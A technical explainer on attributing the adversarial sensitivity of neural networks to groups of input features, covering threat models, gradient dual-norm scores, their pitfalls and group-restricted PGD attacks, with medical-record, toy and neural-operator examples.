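# Attributing the adversarial sensitivity of neural networks to groups of input features

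## What does it mean to attribute adversarial sensitivity to a group of features?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model make a different prediction. Altering a few pixels can change an image classifier's label, and altering a few entries in a medical record can change a model's prediction from death to recovery. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classes using such perturbations as an evasion attack, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself.

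Attributing adversarial sensitivity to groups of features means finding which groups make a model vulnerable to attack. Most models take many inputs of different kinds, and an attacker may be able to do far more through some of them than through others. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) looked for the vulnerable inputs of a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The network takes six vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory values, such as sodium, measured over 48 hours. For each patient, they searched for a small set of small changes that flipped the prediction, then recorded which measurements had been changed. For more than half of the patients the model predicted would live, changing about 3% of the record was enough, with no single change larger than 15%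 of that measurement's observed range.

If we summarize such a result as "sodium makes this model vulnerable", we could mean several different things, some of which can be false when others are true.

### Margin, threat model and budget

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the best other score. If the mortality network gave "survives" a score of 3.1 and "dies" a score of 1.1, the margin would be 2, and the prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. (During an attack the margin keeps referring to the class that the model predicted for the unchanged input. Otherwise it could never go negative.)

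Many attacks instead target the loss, which training minimizes and which grows as the model does worse on the correct label. With two classes the choice hardly matters, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + e^(−m)) for a correct prediction with margin m, so whatever lowers the margin raises the loss. With three or more classes, a change to the input can raise the loss without lowering the margin, because the cross-entropy depends on every other class's score and the margin only on the highest of them.

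"Small" also needs a definition, which the threat model provides. It specifies which features an attacker may change, by how much, and in which norm and units the change is measured. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for specifying a threat model even when nobody has a real attacker in mind, because without one no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates under different threat models or attack objectives cannot be compared directly because they do not measure the same risk.

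The norm measures the size of a vector of changes as a single number, and the budget, written ε, is the largest size the threat model allows. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any one feature, so an attacker may change every feature by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes; under either, changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed features, regardless of how much each one changes. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) uses the ℓ0 norm, with an attacker who may change at most b features by any amount. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) has a more flexible scheme in which each feature has its own permitted interval and cost, and the attacker has a total budget. An interval of [0, 0] freezes a feature,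 so one can isolate a group by freezing every feature outside it.

Units matter more for a hospital record than for an image, because pixels share a scale and clinical measurements do not. A change of 1 is minor for sodium in millimoles per litre and enormous for creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, so a norm over raw values would treat very different changes as equal. Sun and colleagues rescaled every measurement so that its observed minimum became 0 and its maximum 1. The common alternative is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The two methods define different threat models, though papers often present them as mere preprocessing. A measurement with long tails covers many standard deviations between its minimum and maximum, so with the same ε on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can shift it by more standard deviations than they could shift a measurement with short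 tails.

### The largest fall in margin through one group

Fix an input x and write m(x) for its margin. The adversarial sensitivity at x is the largest fall in margin that an attacker can cause within the budget:

S(x, ε) = max [ m(x) − m(x + δ) ] over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A group is a set of input features scored together. The sensitivity of a group G is the same maximum with every other feature held fixed:

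S(G; x, ε) = max [ m(x) − m(x + δ) ] over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside G.

Because a group's sensitivity is a maximum, it assumes an attacker who finds the best permitted change, however much knowledge of the model that requires. It is never negative, since the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Adding a feature to a group cannot lower its sensitivity, because the attacker may ignore the new feature. Comparing groups by sensitivity therefore favors larger ones.

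The sensitivities of separate groups need not add up to the sensitivity of the whole input, so a group's sensitivity cannot yet be treated as its share of the total. The sum is too large when an attacker could use the full budget on either group alone but has to split it to attack both. The sum is too small when changing two groups causes damage only if both are changed together, because each group then has zero sensitivity on its own.

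One can also reverse the definition and ask for the smallest change within G that flips the prediction. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity Robustness-S, for a feature set S. It is the smallest budget at which the group's sensitivity equals the margin, so a low Robustness-S means a vulnerable group. The two definitions match the two families into which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing attacks. Fixed-budget attacks do as much damage as they can within ε, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that works. The paper also points out that an attack may do well at one ε and poorly at another. Similarly, one group can be more sensitive than another at a budget of 0.1 but less sensitive at 0.5, if the network responds steeply to it at first and then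 levels off.

Nobody computes these quantities exactly for a large network. Hsieh and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves large instances in reasonable time. An actual attack finds some damaging change, but a better one may exist, so a measured group sensitivity is a lower bound. Verification methods, which prove that no change within a given size can flip the prediction, give an upper bound, but Hsieh and colleagues judged them too slow and often much too loose for their purpose. How far the measured sensitivity falls below the true value depends on details such as the attack's implementation, so a group can look safe because the code was poor. In the tests that Cinà and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one well-known attack scored 90.9% of the best achievable result in one software library and 26%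 in another.

### Why groups, and which ones

Groups are often a better unit of attribution than single features. A category with C levels is usually one-hot encoded, with a separate zero-or-one column for each level. Changing the category switches one column off and another on, so a score for one column describes a change that cannot occur between valid records. In a photograph, a region might mean something to the person who has to act on the result, while a single pixel does not.

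The entries in Sun and colleagues' data can be grouped in several ways. Each patient's record has 19 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries. Summing over the hours gives 19 groups, one per measurement, which suits a hospital deciding which laboratory test to repeat. Summing over the measurements gives 48 groups, one per hour, which suits someone worried about late corrections to the record. The entries can also be split into vital signs and laboratory values, because these come from different equipment and perhaps through different computer systems. Defences tend to work at this last level, since securing a sensor, data feed or supplier protects every feature that comes from it. A sensible grouping follows the places where an attacker or defender could intervene.

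Another approach is to search for the group. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes an "optimal set" of k variables as the combination that allows the closest adversarial example, and Hsieh and colleagues build such sets greedily, one feature at a time. This search finds the members of a group of fixed size, whereas attribution to known groups computes a score for members already chosen. The resulting set shows where one input is most vulnerable, but its features may be spread across sources that a defender could not protect as a unit, and they will usually differ for the next input. Unless stated otherwise, the groups below are fixed in advance and form a partition of the input (every feature belongs to exactly one group).

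### Four questions that share a vocabulary

"Important", "sensitive" and "robust" all have several meanings in this literature. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) criticizes papers for using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. At least four questions about groups of features get mixed up: which group an attacker can exploit, which group contributed to a particular prediction, which group the model depends on overall, and whether the explanation itself is stable when someone tampers with the input.

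The group-restricted maximum measures how much an attacker could exploit a group of features on one input, and its average over many inputs measures this for a model. The changes made by a particular attack are weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues scored measurements by the changes found in patients' adversarial records. For each measurement and hour, they multiplied the largest change in any record by the fraction of records changed there, then summed over the hours. For attacks from predicted survival to predicted death, sodium ranked first (0.64) and arterial carbon dioxide second (0.61), with lactate 16th of 19 (0.08). For attacks in the opposite direction, creatinine ranked first (1.95) and lactate third (0.72). A ranking of measurements is therefore incomplete unless the threat model specifies the direction of the attack.

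The scores can also misrepresent how vulnerable a measurement is. An attack that prefers few changes will alter the best measurement and leave a near-equivalent one alone, so the second scores low even if an attacker confined to it could do almost as well. The score also rises with the size of the change, although needing a larger change is a sign of resistance. Sun and colleagues found the direction from death to survival harder to attack, yet the top scores are higher in that direction. The scores can also reflect the attack algorithm's bias towards certain types of feature. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, found that all but one of the attacks it tested concentrate on numerical features and largely leave categorical ones alone, however many of them the data contains.

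Most people in the field use "attribution" to mean the question about contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as decomposing a single prediction into one number per feature. Most methods try to make these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and some reference prediction. Changing the reference (all zeros, the average patient, a sample of real patients) changes the question, and methods that use different references give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

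Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, traced much of this disagreement to its source by using data whose true structure they knew. In their first example the outcome is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise,

where X₁ has mean 0, X₂ has mean 2, X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, and X₄ is zero or one. They trained a small network on 2,000 such cases and applied the common attribution methods. The plain gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes per unit change in each feature, came out close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄ in practically every case. That is the right answer to "how fast does the output respond?" and the wrong answer to "how much did this feature add?". When X₁ happens to be 0 it adds nothing, and its gradient is still 1. The reverse happens with X₃. At X₃ = 0 the slope of the square is zero, yet the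 average of X₃² over the data is 1, so measured against the average prediction the feature has just subtracted 1.

Koenen and Wright's larger simulations support this. With 12 features of known effect, the correlation between plain gradients and the true contributions of continuous features scattered around zero, no better than guessing. With 20 features of which only half mattered, plain gradients identified the relevant half almost perfectly for linear effects. The plain gradient therefore measures sensitivity, not contribution. Koenen and Wright attribute most of the remaining disagreement among methods to different references. Their synthetic data had no correlations or interactions, so the simulations don't show how the methods compare on messier data, but the distinction between sensitivity and contribution is a matter of definition and doesn't depend on them. Sensitivity is what matters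 to an attacker, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) links a network's vulnerability to small changes directly to the size of its input gradients.

People do conflate contribution and exploitation. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents an attack on tabular models that uses SHAP, a widely used contribution score, to decide which features to change, and describes the top-ranked features as the most sensitive. The attack often succeeds more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the models are fragile, but much weaker evidence that SHAP ranks the most exploitable features highest, because many other rankings might work as well against a fragile model.

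Hsieh and colleagues deliberately connect contribution and adversarial sensitivity. Contribution scores usually require "removing" a feature, typically by setting it to a reference value, and this introduces a bias. If the reference is black, bright pixels change a lot and dark ones hardly at all, so the explanation may miss a dark-coloured dog. Hsieh and colleagues propose perturbing features adversarially instead. They assume that changing the other features should have little effect when the important ones are held fixed, and that even small changes should flip the prediction when only the important features can change. The second assumption in effect defines importance as exploitability. This is reasonable, but X₁ = 0 in Koenen and Wright's example would then count as important even though it contributes nothing.

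A model's dependence on a group of features is how much its output changes when the group's values vary across the range found in the data. An attacker who starts from one input with a budget of a tenth of a standard deviation can explore only a tiny part of that range. Small but steep fluctuations in the network's output can therefore be useful to the attacker while being nearly irrelevant to the model's overall behaviour.

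The stability of explanations is a separate matter, though the shared vocabulary makes it easy to confuse with the rest. It concerns how much the attribution scores, rather than the prediction, change when the input changes slightly. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), the usual tests keep the model unchanged and the prediction the same or nearly so. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this stability attributional robustness and note that it is also called "sensitivity". They argue that existing tests still partly measure the model's own lack of robustness. When they added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy versions. An explanation that changes along with the prediction may be correct to do so. They propose comparing only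 inputs for which the network gives the predicted class nearly the same score.

Even so, some papers describe the robustness of a model's predictions as the robustness of an explanation method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) lists "perturbing important features can easily change model prediction" under the robustness of explanation methods, and Kiourti and colleagues describe Robustness-S as a measure of how robust an attribution method is. But Hsieh and colleagues define Robustness-S using only a model, an input and a set of features, with no explanation method. The two kinds of robustness can differ widely. For example, a linear model has the same gradient at every input, so a gradient explanation of it is perfectly stable, but an attacker may still flip its predictions easily.

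### The ten-feature example

A toy case small enough to work out by hand will serve to compare the methods. Take a linear margin over ten features:

m(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀.

Each feature has mean zero and a standard deviation of one, so a budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation for every feature. For now, the features are independent. Group A contains only x₁, and group B contains the other nine features. The current input has a margin of 2.

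Two inputs can have the same margin but different group contributions, measured here against a reference of all zeros. If x₁ is 2/3 and the other features are zero, group A contributes the entire margin. If x₂ and x₃ are 1 and the other features are zero, group B contributes all of it. The attacker's task is the same in both cases, because a change δ shifts the margin by 3δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀ whatever the input.

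An attacker wants to take this margin from 2 to below zero with as small a change as possible. Either group could be held responsible for making this possible. The feature in A has a coefficient of 3, three times as large as any other in the model, but the coefficients of the nine features in B add up to 9.

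## How does the input gradient divide sensitivity among groups?

For the ten-feature model, the gradient assigns group A a quarter, half or all of the sensitivity, depending on which norm limits the attacker. The gradient's entries, g₁, …, g_d, are the slopes of the margin in each of the d features. A single backward pass through the network gives every slope, so gradient scores take little computation, and most other methods start from them or are compared with them.

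### From a budget to a dual norm

For a small enough change δ, a differentiable network behaves almost like a linear function:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The attacker wants the added terms to be as negative as the budget allows. An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature's change separately, so the attacker moves every feature by the full ε against its slope, and the margin falls by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Under an ℓ2 budget, changing one feature more leaves less room to change the others. The best change points directly against the gradient, moving steeper features further, and the margin falls by ε√(g₁² + … + g_d²). An ℓ1 budget limits the total absolute change across features. Each unit of change to feature i lowers the margin by at most |gᵢ|, so the attacker changes only the steepest feature, and the margin falls by ε·max|gᵢ|.

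All three follow from the rule that the largest fall is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is the largest value that g₁u₁ + … + g_du_d can take when u has size at most 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves the same rule for the loss. To first order, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of its gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The effects of random noise would mostly cancel across features, but an attacker picks the sign of every change so that the effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks mainly because of their linear nature. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to nonlinearity and overfitting.

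Confining the attacker to a group G removes every other feature from the sum, so

S(G; x, ε) ≈ ε‖g_G‖_q,

where g_G contains only the group's slopes. Under ℓ∞, these scores add up across a partition to the score of the whole input. Under ℓ2, their squares add up. Under ℓ1, nothing adds up, and the whole input's score is simply the largest group score.

A group's gradient share is its fraction of the summed absolute slopes under ℓ∞, or of the summed squared slopes under ℓ2. In both cases, it equals the fraction of the fall that the best attack on the whole input achieves through that group. Defined as this fraction of the fall, the ℓ1 share is 1 for the group with the steepest feature and 0 for the others, barring ties. The share does not measure the fall that an attack on the group alone could produce. Under ℓ2, an attack that uses the whole budget on a group with a share of one half can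 produce 71% of the full fall.

In the ten-feature example the gradient is (3, 1, …, 1) everywhere. The margin is linear, so these figures are exact at any budget:

| Budget | Score of A | Score of B | Whole input | Shares of A and B | Smallest ε that flips a margin of 2 (A alone, B alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.67, 0.22 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.67, 0.67 |
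| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 0.67, 2 |

Group A's score is the same under every norm because the group has only one feature. Group B's score changes because the norm determines how much the effects of its nine weak features can combine. Someone who has corrupted an entire data feed is closer to the ℓ∞ attacker, and someone who pays for each alteration is closer to the ℓ1 attacker.

### Does the estimate predict real attacks?

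*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* tested this on CIFAR-10 by training many convolutional networks with the same architecture but different training methods and regularization strengths. It then attacked them with an iterated method that could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range. Plots of vulnerability against average gradient size put the networks close to a single curve, however they had been trained. This is good evidence that first-order effects explain much of the vulnerability to tiny perturbations. But the experiment compared whole networks, and a method that ranks networks correctly could still misrank the groups of input features for a single network.

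The same experiment found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across networks, so penalizing either one during training had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to the slopes behaving like uncorrelated draws with equal variance, which makes the two norms proportional for a fixed number of features. But the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of that number, so the choice of norm matters when comparing groups of different sizes.

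### From one input to the whole model

A gradient describes a model's sensitivity at one input, so describing its overall sensitivity requires averaging over many inputs. Averaging the signed slopes doesn't work because positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, if a feature enters the margin as a square and its values are symmetric around zero, its average slope is zero even though an attacker can exploit it at almost every input.

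The usual measures are the mean absolute slope and the mean squared slope, which can rank features differently. If one feature has a slope of 1 at every input, and another has a slope of 10 at 4% of inputs and zero elsewhere, their mean absolute slopes are 1 and 0.4, but their mean squared slopes are 1 and 4. The mean absolute slope suits an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each feature by up to ε, because ε times its sum over a group is the average first-order fall in the output from attacking that group. Mean squared slopes sum across groups to the mean squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, but they give extra weight to the few inputs where the model is very steep. They also bound the variance of the output, through the Poincaré inequality.

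The average gradient outer product collects the mean squares in a matrix,

M = (1/n) Σ g(xⱼ) g(xⱼ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over n inputs. The diagonal holds each feature's mean squared slope, so summing the diagonal entries of a group gives its mean squared ℓ2 score. The other entries show whether two features tend to be steep at the same inputs and in the same direction. This matters for an attacker who must apply one fixed change δ to every input, because the mean squared first-order effect of that change is δᵀMδ. For the ten-feature example, the diagonal is (9, 1, …, 1), and each group's block sums to 9.

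*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses the matrix to filter gradients on tabular data, keeping only the matrix's strongest directions. On a synthetic task with 5 informative features and 15 noise features, the input-times-gradient method assigned 29.9% of its attribution to the noise features, and the filtered version assigned 6.6%. This helps if the aim is to recover the rule that generated the data. But a network trained on noise features may respond to them, and an attacker can then use them. A score for adversarial sensitivity should therefore keep the directions that this filter removes.

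The scores also depend on which inputs are averaged. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Scores computed on training data would therefore understate the network's sensitivity to attacks on new inputs.

### Group size and units

Large groups have an advantage even before training. In a fully connected network with standard random weights, every input has a slope of about the same typical size, so a group with 90 of 100 features has an ℓ∞ gradient share of about 90%.

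One way to correct for this is to divide a group's score by the score it would have if all its slopes were 1. For a group of k features, the divisor is k under ℓ∞ and √k under ℓ2. The result is an average slope, and in the ten-feature example it favors A by 3 to 1 under both norms.

Another way is to adjust each group's budget for its size. If d features each change by about ε∞, the whole change has an ℓp norm of about ε∞·d^(1/p). *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* uses this formula to match budgets across norms and image sizes. Applying it to groups gives every group the same typical change per feature. Group B's ℓ2 budget becomes three times group A's, so group B's ℓ2 score rises from 3 to 9 while group A's stays at 3.

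The first correction, dividing by size, removes B's advantage, and the second, scaling the budget, restores it in full. Dividing by size is appropriate for deciding which kind of measurement to examine more closely. Scaling the budget is appropriate when an attacker controls an entire source and can disturb everything that comes from it. For a decision about securing the source, B's size advantage is real, and dividing by size would hide a vulnerability.

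However, a group's size sometimes reflects only how the data are stored. The same paper enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew with the square root of the number of inputs. Strong adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it. Likewise, a vital sign recorded every minute could rank above one recorded every hour in sensitivity just because it was recorded more often, not for any medical reason.

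A group's share also depends on the units of its features. Switching creatinine from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre divides its slope by about 88, though the model's predictions stay the same. In the ten-feature example, replacing x₁ with z = 3x₁ makes every slope 1, and A's ℓ∞ share drops from 25% to 10%. The drop is correct if ε applies to z, because the attacker can then move x₁ only a third as far. Multiplying each slope by the change tᵢ that the attacker may make in that feature's own units keeps the original threat model. The ℓ∞ score of a group is then the sum of tᵢ|gᵢ| over its members, which no longer depends on the units.

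### Loss, margin or class score

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at a correctly classified input is the margin gradient multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor is the same for every feature, so both gradients give the same shares at any one input. Their averages over inputs can differ, because the factor's size falls from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Averages of loss gradients therefore mostly describe inputs near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, rather than the whole dataset. A defender may want this, since those inputs are the easiest to flip.

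With three or more classes, the shares can differ even at one input, because the loss gradient includes the slopes of every rival class, each weighted by that class's predicted probability. A third option, which Katakam uses, is to take the gradient of the predicted class's score alone. This can mislead, because a feature that raises every class score equally has a steep slope on this measure but cannot change the predicted class.

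Comparing raw scores between models can mislead for a related reason. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by ten multiplies its gradient by ten but leaves every decision unchanged. This scaling doesn't affect shares or the ratio m/‖g_G‖_q. The ratio is the first-order estimate of the smallest budget that changes the prediction when only group G is perturbed.

### When the slope misleads

A unit saturates when its output levels off, so that small changes to its input have little effect. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) analyses a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)w. Where the activation H is flat, H′ is close to zero, so every slope is too, even if the weights are large. Saturation shrinks all the slopes by the same factor, so each group's share of the sensitivity stays the same. In a deeper network, one group may feed a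 saturated unit while another does not, so saturation can change the shares.

The input gradient can rank groups in the wrong order. For example, a network with ordinary ReLU units can compute a margin that contains the terms min(10a, 1) + b. At an input where a = 0.2, the first term is flat, so the gradient gives the group {a} a score of 0 and {b} a score of 1. But with a budget of 0.3, an attacker can reduce the margin by 2 by lowering a to −0.1, and by only 0.3 by changing b.

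Curvature can have the same effect without any flat region. Suppose the margin contains −5a² + b and a = 0. The slope of a is zero, but changing a by ε lowers the margin by 5ε², while changing b by ε lowers it by ε. At a budget of 0.1, b is more exploitable (0.1 against 0.05), but at 0.5, a is more exploitable (1.25 against 0.5). First-order scores all grow in proportion to ε, so they can never show this reversal. Bhusal and colleagues show that, for their one-layer model, the gradient can change by at most the largest curvature of H times ‖w‖² times the distance moved. A gradient score is therefore most reliable when the budget is small and the gradient changes slowly.

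Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are uninformative even though small changes to the input can cause errors. For example, a preprocessing step that rounds one group's values makes that group's gradients zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers can get around masking with a differentiable approximation to the network. A group with a near-zero gradient share may therefore be safe, saturated or masked, and only an attack can distinguish these cases.

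### Concentrated slopes and attacks on few inputs

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared slopes with attacks on models of a heat exchanger. The models are neural operators, networks that map one function to another, here from boundary conditions to the resulting flow. They take 102 inputs (inlet velocity, inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall) and predict pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points.

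With 15,908 outputs there is no single margin, so the gradient becomes a Jacobian, a matrix with one column per input that holds the slopes of every output. The ℓ2 norm of column i, written sᵢ, measures how strongly that input moves the whole predicted field. Roy and colleagues estimated these norms by automatic differentiation, with 30 random projections for each of 50 test cases, and summarized their concentration as an effective dimension:

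d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

It equals 1 when one input has all the sensitivity and 102 when every input has the same amount. For the ten-feature example it would be 12²/18 = 8.

The attacks used differential evolution, a gradient-free search that repeatedly mutates a population of candidates and keeps the better ones. Each attack could replace up to k inputs with values within one standard deviation of their training means, and it succeeded if it changed the predicted field by more than 30%.

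| Model | Effective dimension | Success, 1 input | Success, 3 inputs | Success, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

When the attacker could change only one input, POD-DeepONet, the model with the most concentrated sensitivity, was the easiest to break. When the attacker could change three, attacks on S-DeepONet succeeded almost four times as often as attacks on POD-DeepONet. POD-DeepONet has only one input worth attacking, so being able to change more inputs hardly helps the attacker.

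Roy and colleagues explain the reversal mainly by magnitude. The mean column norm is 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet and 0.0008 for S-DeepONet. But this mean covers all 102 inputs, so a model with one active input will have a low mean because the other 101 norms are close to zero. Multiplying by 102 gives totals of about 0.031 for POD-DeepONet and 0.082 for S-DeepONet. Nearly all of POD-DeepONet's total comes from one input. If S-DeepONet's total were spread evenly over 4.35 inputs, each would contribute about 0.019. Changing one input would then have a larger effect in POD-DeepONet (0.031 against 0.019), while changing three would have a larger effect in S-DeepONet (0.056 against 0.031) if their effects pointed the same way. This rough calculation reproduces the reversal without assuming that POD-DeepONet is only weakly sensitive to its active input.

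The paper also credits the design of POD-DeepONet, which builds each field from 32 fixed patterns. Using fixed patterns may help, but it limits the shape of an error more directly than its size.

The inputs form one group of two global settings, velocity and temperature, and another of 100 heat-flux values. In three of the models, every successful one-input attack changed velocity or temperature, and in S-DeepONet 79% did, so most of these attacks changed a group with only 2% of the features. When more inputs could be changed, the attacks on POD-DeepONet also altered many heat-flux values, although the Jacobian column norms for those values were around 10⁻¹². The search changed them only to fill its remaining allowance. Counting altered features would therefore attribute sensitivity to the heat-flux group that it doesn't have, an error that using the Jacobian avoids.

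The study also gives an example of misleading gradients. In a separate comparison with three changed inputs, projected gradient descent, an iterated attack that follows the gradient, succeeded on S-DeepONet 6% of the time, compared with 94% for the gradient-free search. On NOMAD it did better than the search, succeeding 30% of the time compared with 22%. Although the gradient attack mostly failed on S-DeepONet, the column norms for that model's heat-flux inputs had a correlation of 0.99 with how often the search chose each input. A failed gradient attack therefore does not by itself discredit a gradient ranking.

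### What adversarial training does to the shares

Adversarial training fits a network to inputs altered by an attack. To first order, this adds a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient, so training against ℓ∞ attacks penalizes the sum of absolute slopes. This penalty pushes small slopes toward zero as strongly as large ones, so slopes that contribute little to accuracy tend to vanish. Training against ℓ2 attacks gives an ℓ2 penalty, which pushes a slope less as it shrinks relative to the others, so it does not tend to eliminate weak features in the same way.

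*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves a version of this for one-layer networks. On average, a training step shrinks the weights of features whose association with the label is weak compared with ε, and it shrinks them more the further the association falls below ε. The theorem also covers the weighted average over a group, provided the group is independent of the other features given the label. In experiments on image data and two tabular datasets, adversarial training gave more concentrated attributions with little loss of accuracy. Penalizing the weights directly worked almost as well for logistic regression but much less well for deep networks.

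*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that minimizes the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity among the most accurate classifiers. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training and requires weight decay of comparable strength, so it does not directly apply to the networks people use.

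Their experiments with deeper networks support the same conclusion. The fraction of slopes below a fixed threshold rose with the training budget, but this would happen even if every slope shrank by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity also rose, which is stronger evidence because that measure does not depend on overall scale. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks increased Hoyer sparsity, which links the concentration to the ℓ∞ norm.

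The size of the effect varies. Bhusal and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all slopes are equal in size and approaches 1 when a single slope dominates. Adversarial training raised the index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, where the training budget was much smaller. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 25 on the third, much larger drops than the 2018 paper reported. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which used a method without gradient scores, also offers some support. It found that an adversarially trained digit classifier tended to need smaller explanations than an ordinary one.

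When sensitivity becomes concentrated in fewer features, a group's share can rise even though its sensitivity falls. Suppose adversarial training reduced every coefficient in the ten-feature example by 0.8, leaving 2.2 for x₁ and 0.2 for each of the others. Group A's ℓ∞ score would fall from 3 to 2.2, but its share would rise from 25% to 55% because B's score would fall from 9 to 1.8. Someone who compared only the shares would wrongly conclude that A had become more sensitive. The whole input's ℓ∞ sensitivity would fall by two thirds, from 12 to 4, but its ℓ1 sensitivity would fall by only about 27%, from 3 to 2.2, because the best ℓ1 attack changes only x₁.

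## How much can an attacker do through one group alone?

The most direct way to measure a group's sensitivity is to attack the model through that group alone and record the damage. An attack can account for flat and curved regions of the model's function that a single gradient can't describe. Unlike a gradient share, the result is an absolute amount, so a group can't look more sensitive just because the others became less sensitive. However, one attack may require computing hundreds of gradients, while a gradient score needs only one.

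### Projected gradient descent with a mask

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input a short way in the direction that lowers the margin, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. Confining the attack to a group G takes one extra step, the mask:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random change to the features in G that fits the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at x + δ.
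3. Set every entry of the gradient outside G to zero.
4. Take a step that lowers the margin. Under ℓ∞, move each feature in G by a fixed amount against the sign of its slope. Under ℓ2, move a fixed distance directly against the masked gradient.
5. Bring δ back within the budget. Under ℓ∞, clip each entry to lie between −ε and ε. Under ℓ2, shrink δ to length ε if it is longer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the δ that gave the lowest margin.

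Under ℓ2, an implementation that scales the full gradient to the step length before applying the mask will take shorter steps in groups that hold less of the gradient. If G holds 1% of the squared gradient norm, its steps will be a tenth as long as intended. With a fixed number of steps, the attack may then stop well short of the budget, making the group look safer than it is.

At a fixed budget, the fall in margin (or the rise in loss) estimates the group's sensitivity, even if the prediction never flips. Estimating Robustness-S, the smallest budget that flips the prediction, takes a binary search. The search starts with one budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds. Each round tests the midpoint, which then replaces whichever of the two budgets had the same outcome. Ten rounds narrow the interval about a thousandfold. Hsieh and colleagues estimate Robustness-S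 this way, with 100 PGD steps per attack.

Measuring the smallest budget that flips the prediction doesn't require choosing ε beforehand, but that budget can be infinite. A group that feeds only saturating units may be unable to flip the prediction however far its values move. If this happens for even one input, the group's average budget is infinite. The median stays finite as long as the group can flip most inputs. The fraction of inputs flipped at each budget is always finite, and it also shows whether the ranking of two groups changes as the budget grows.

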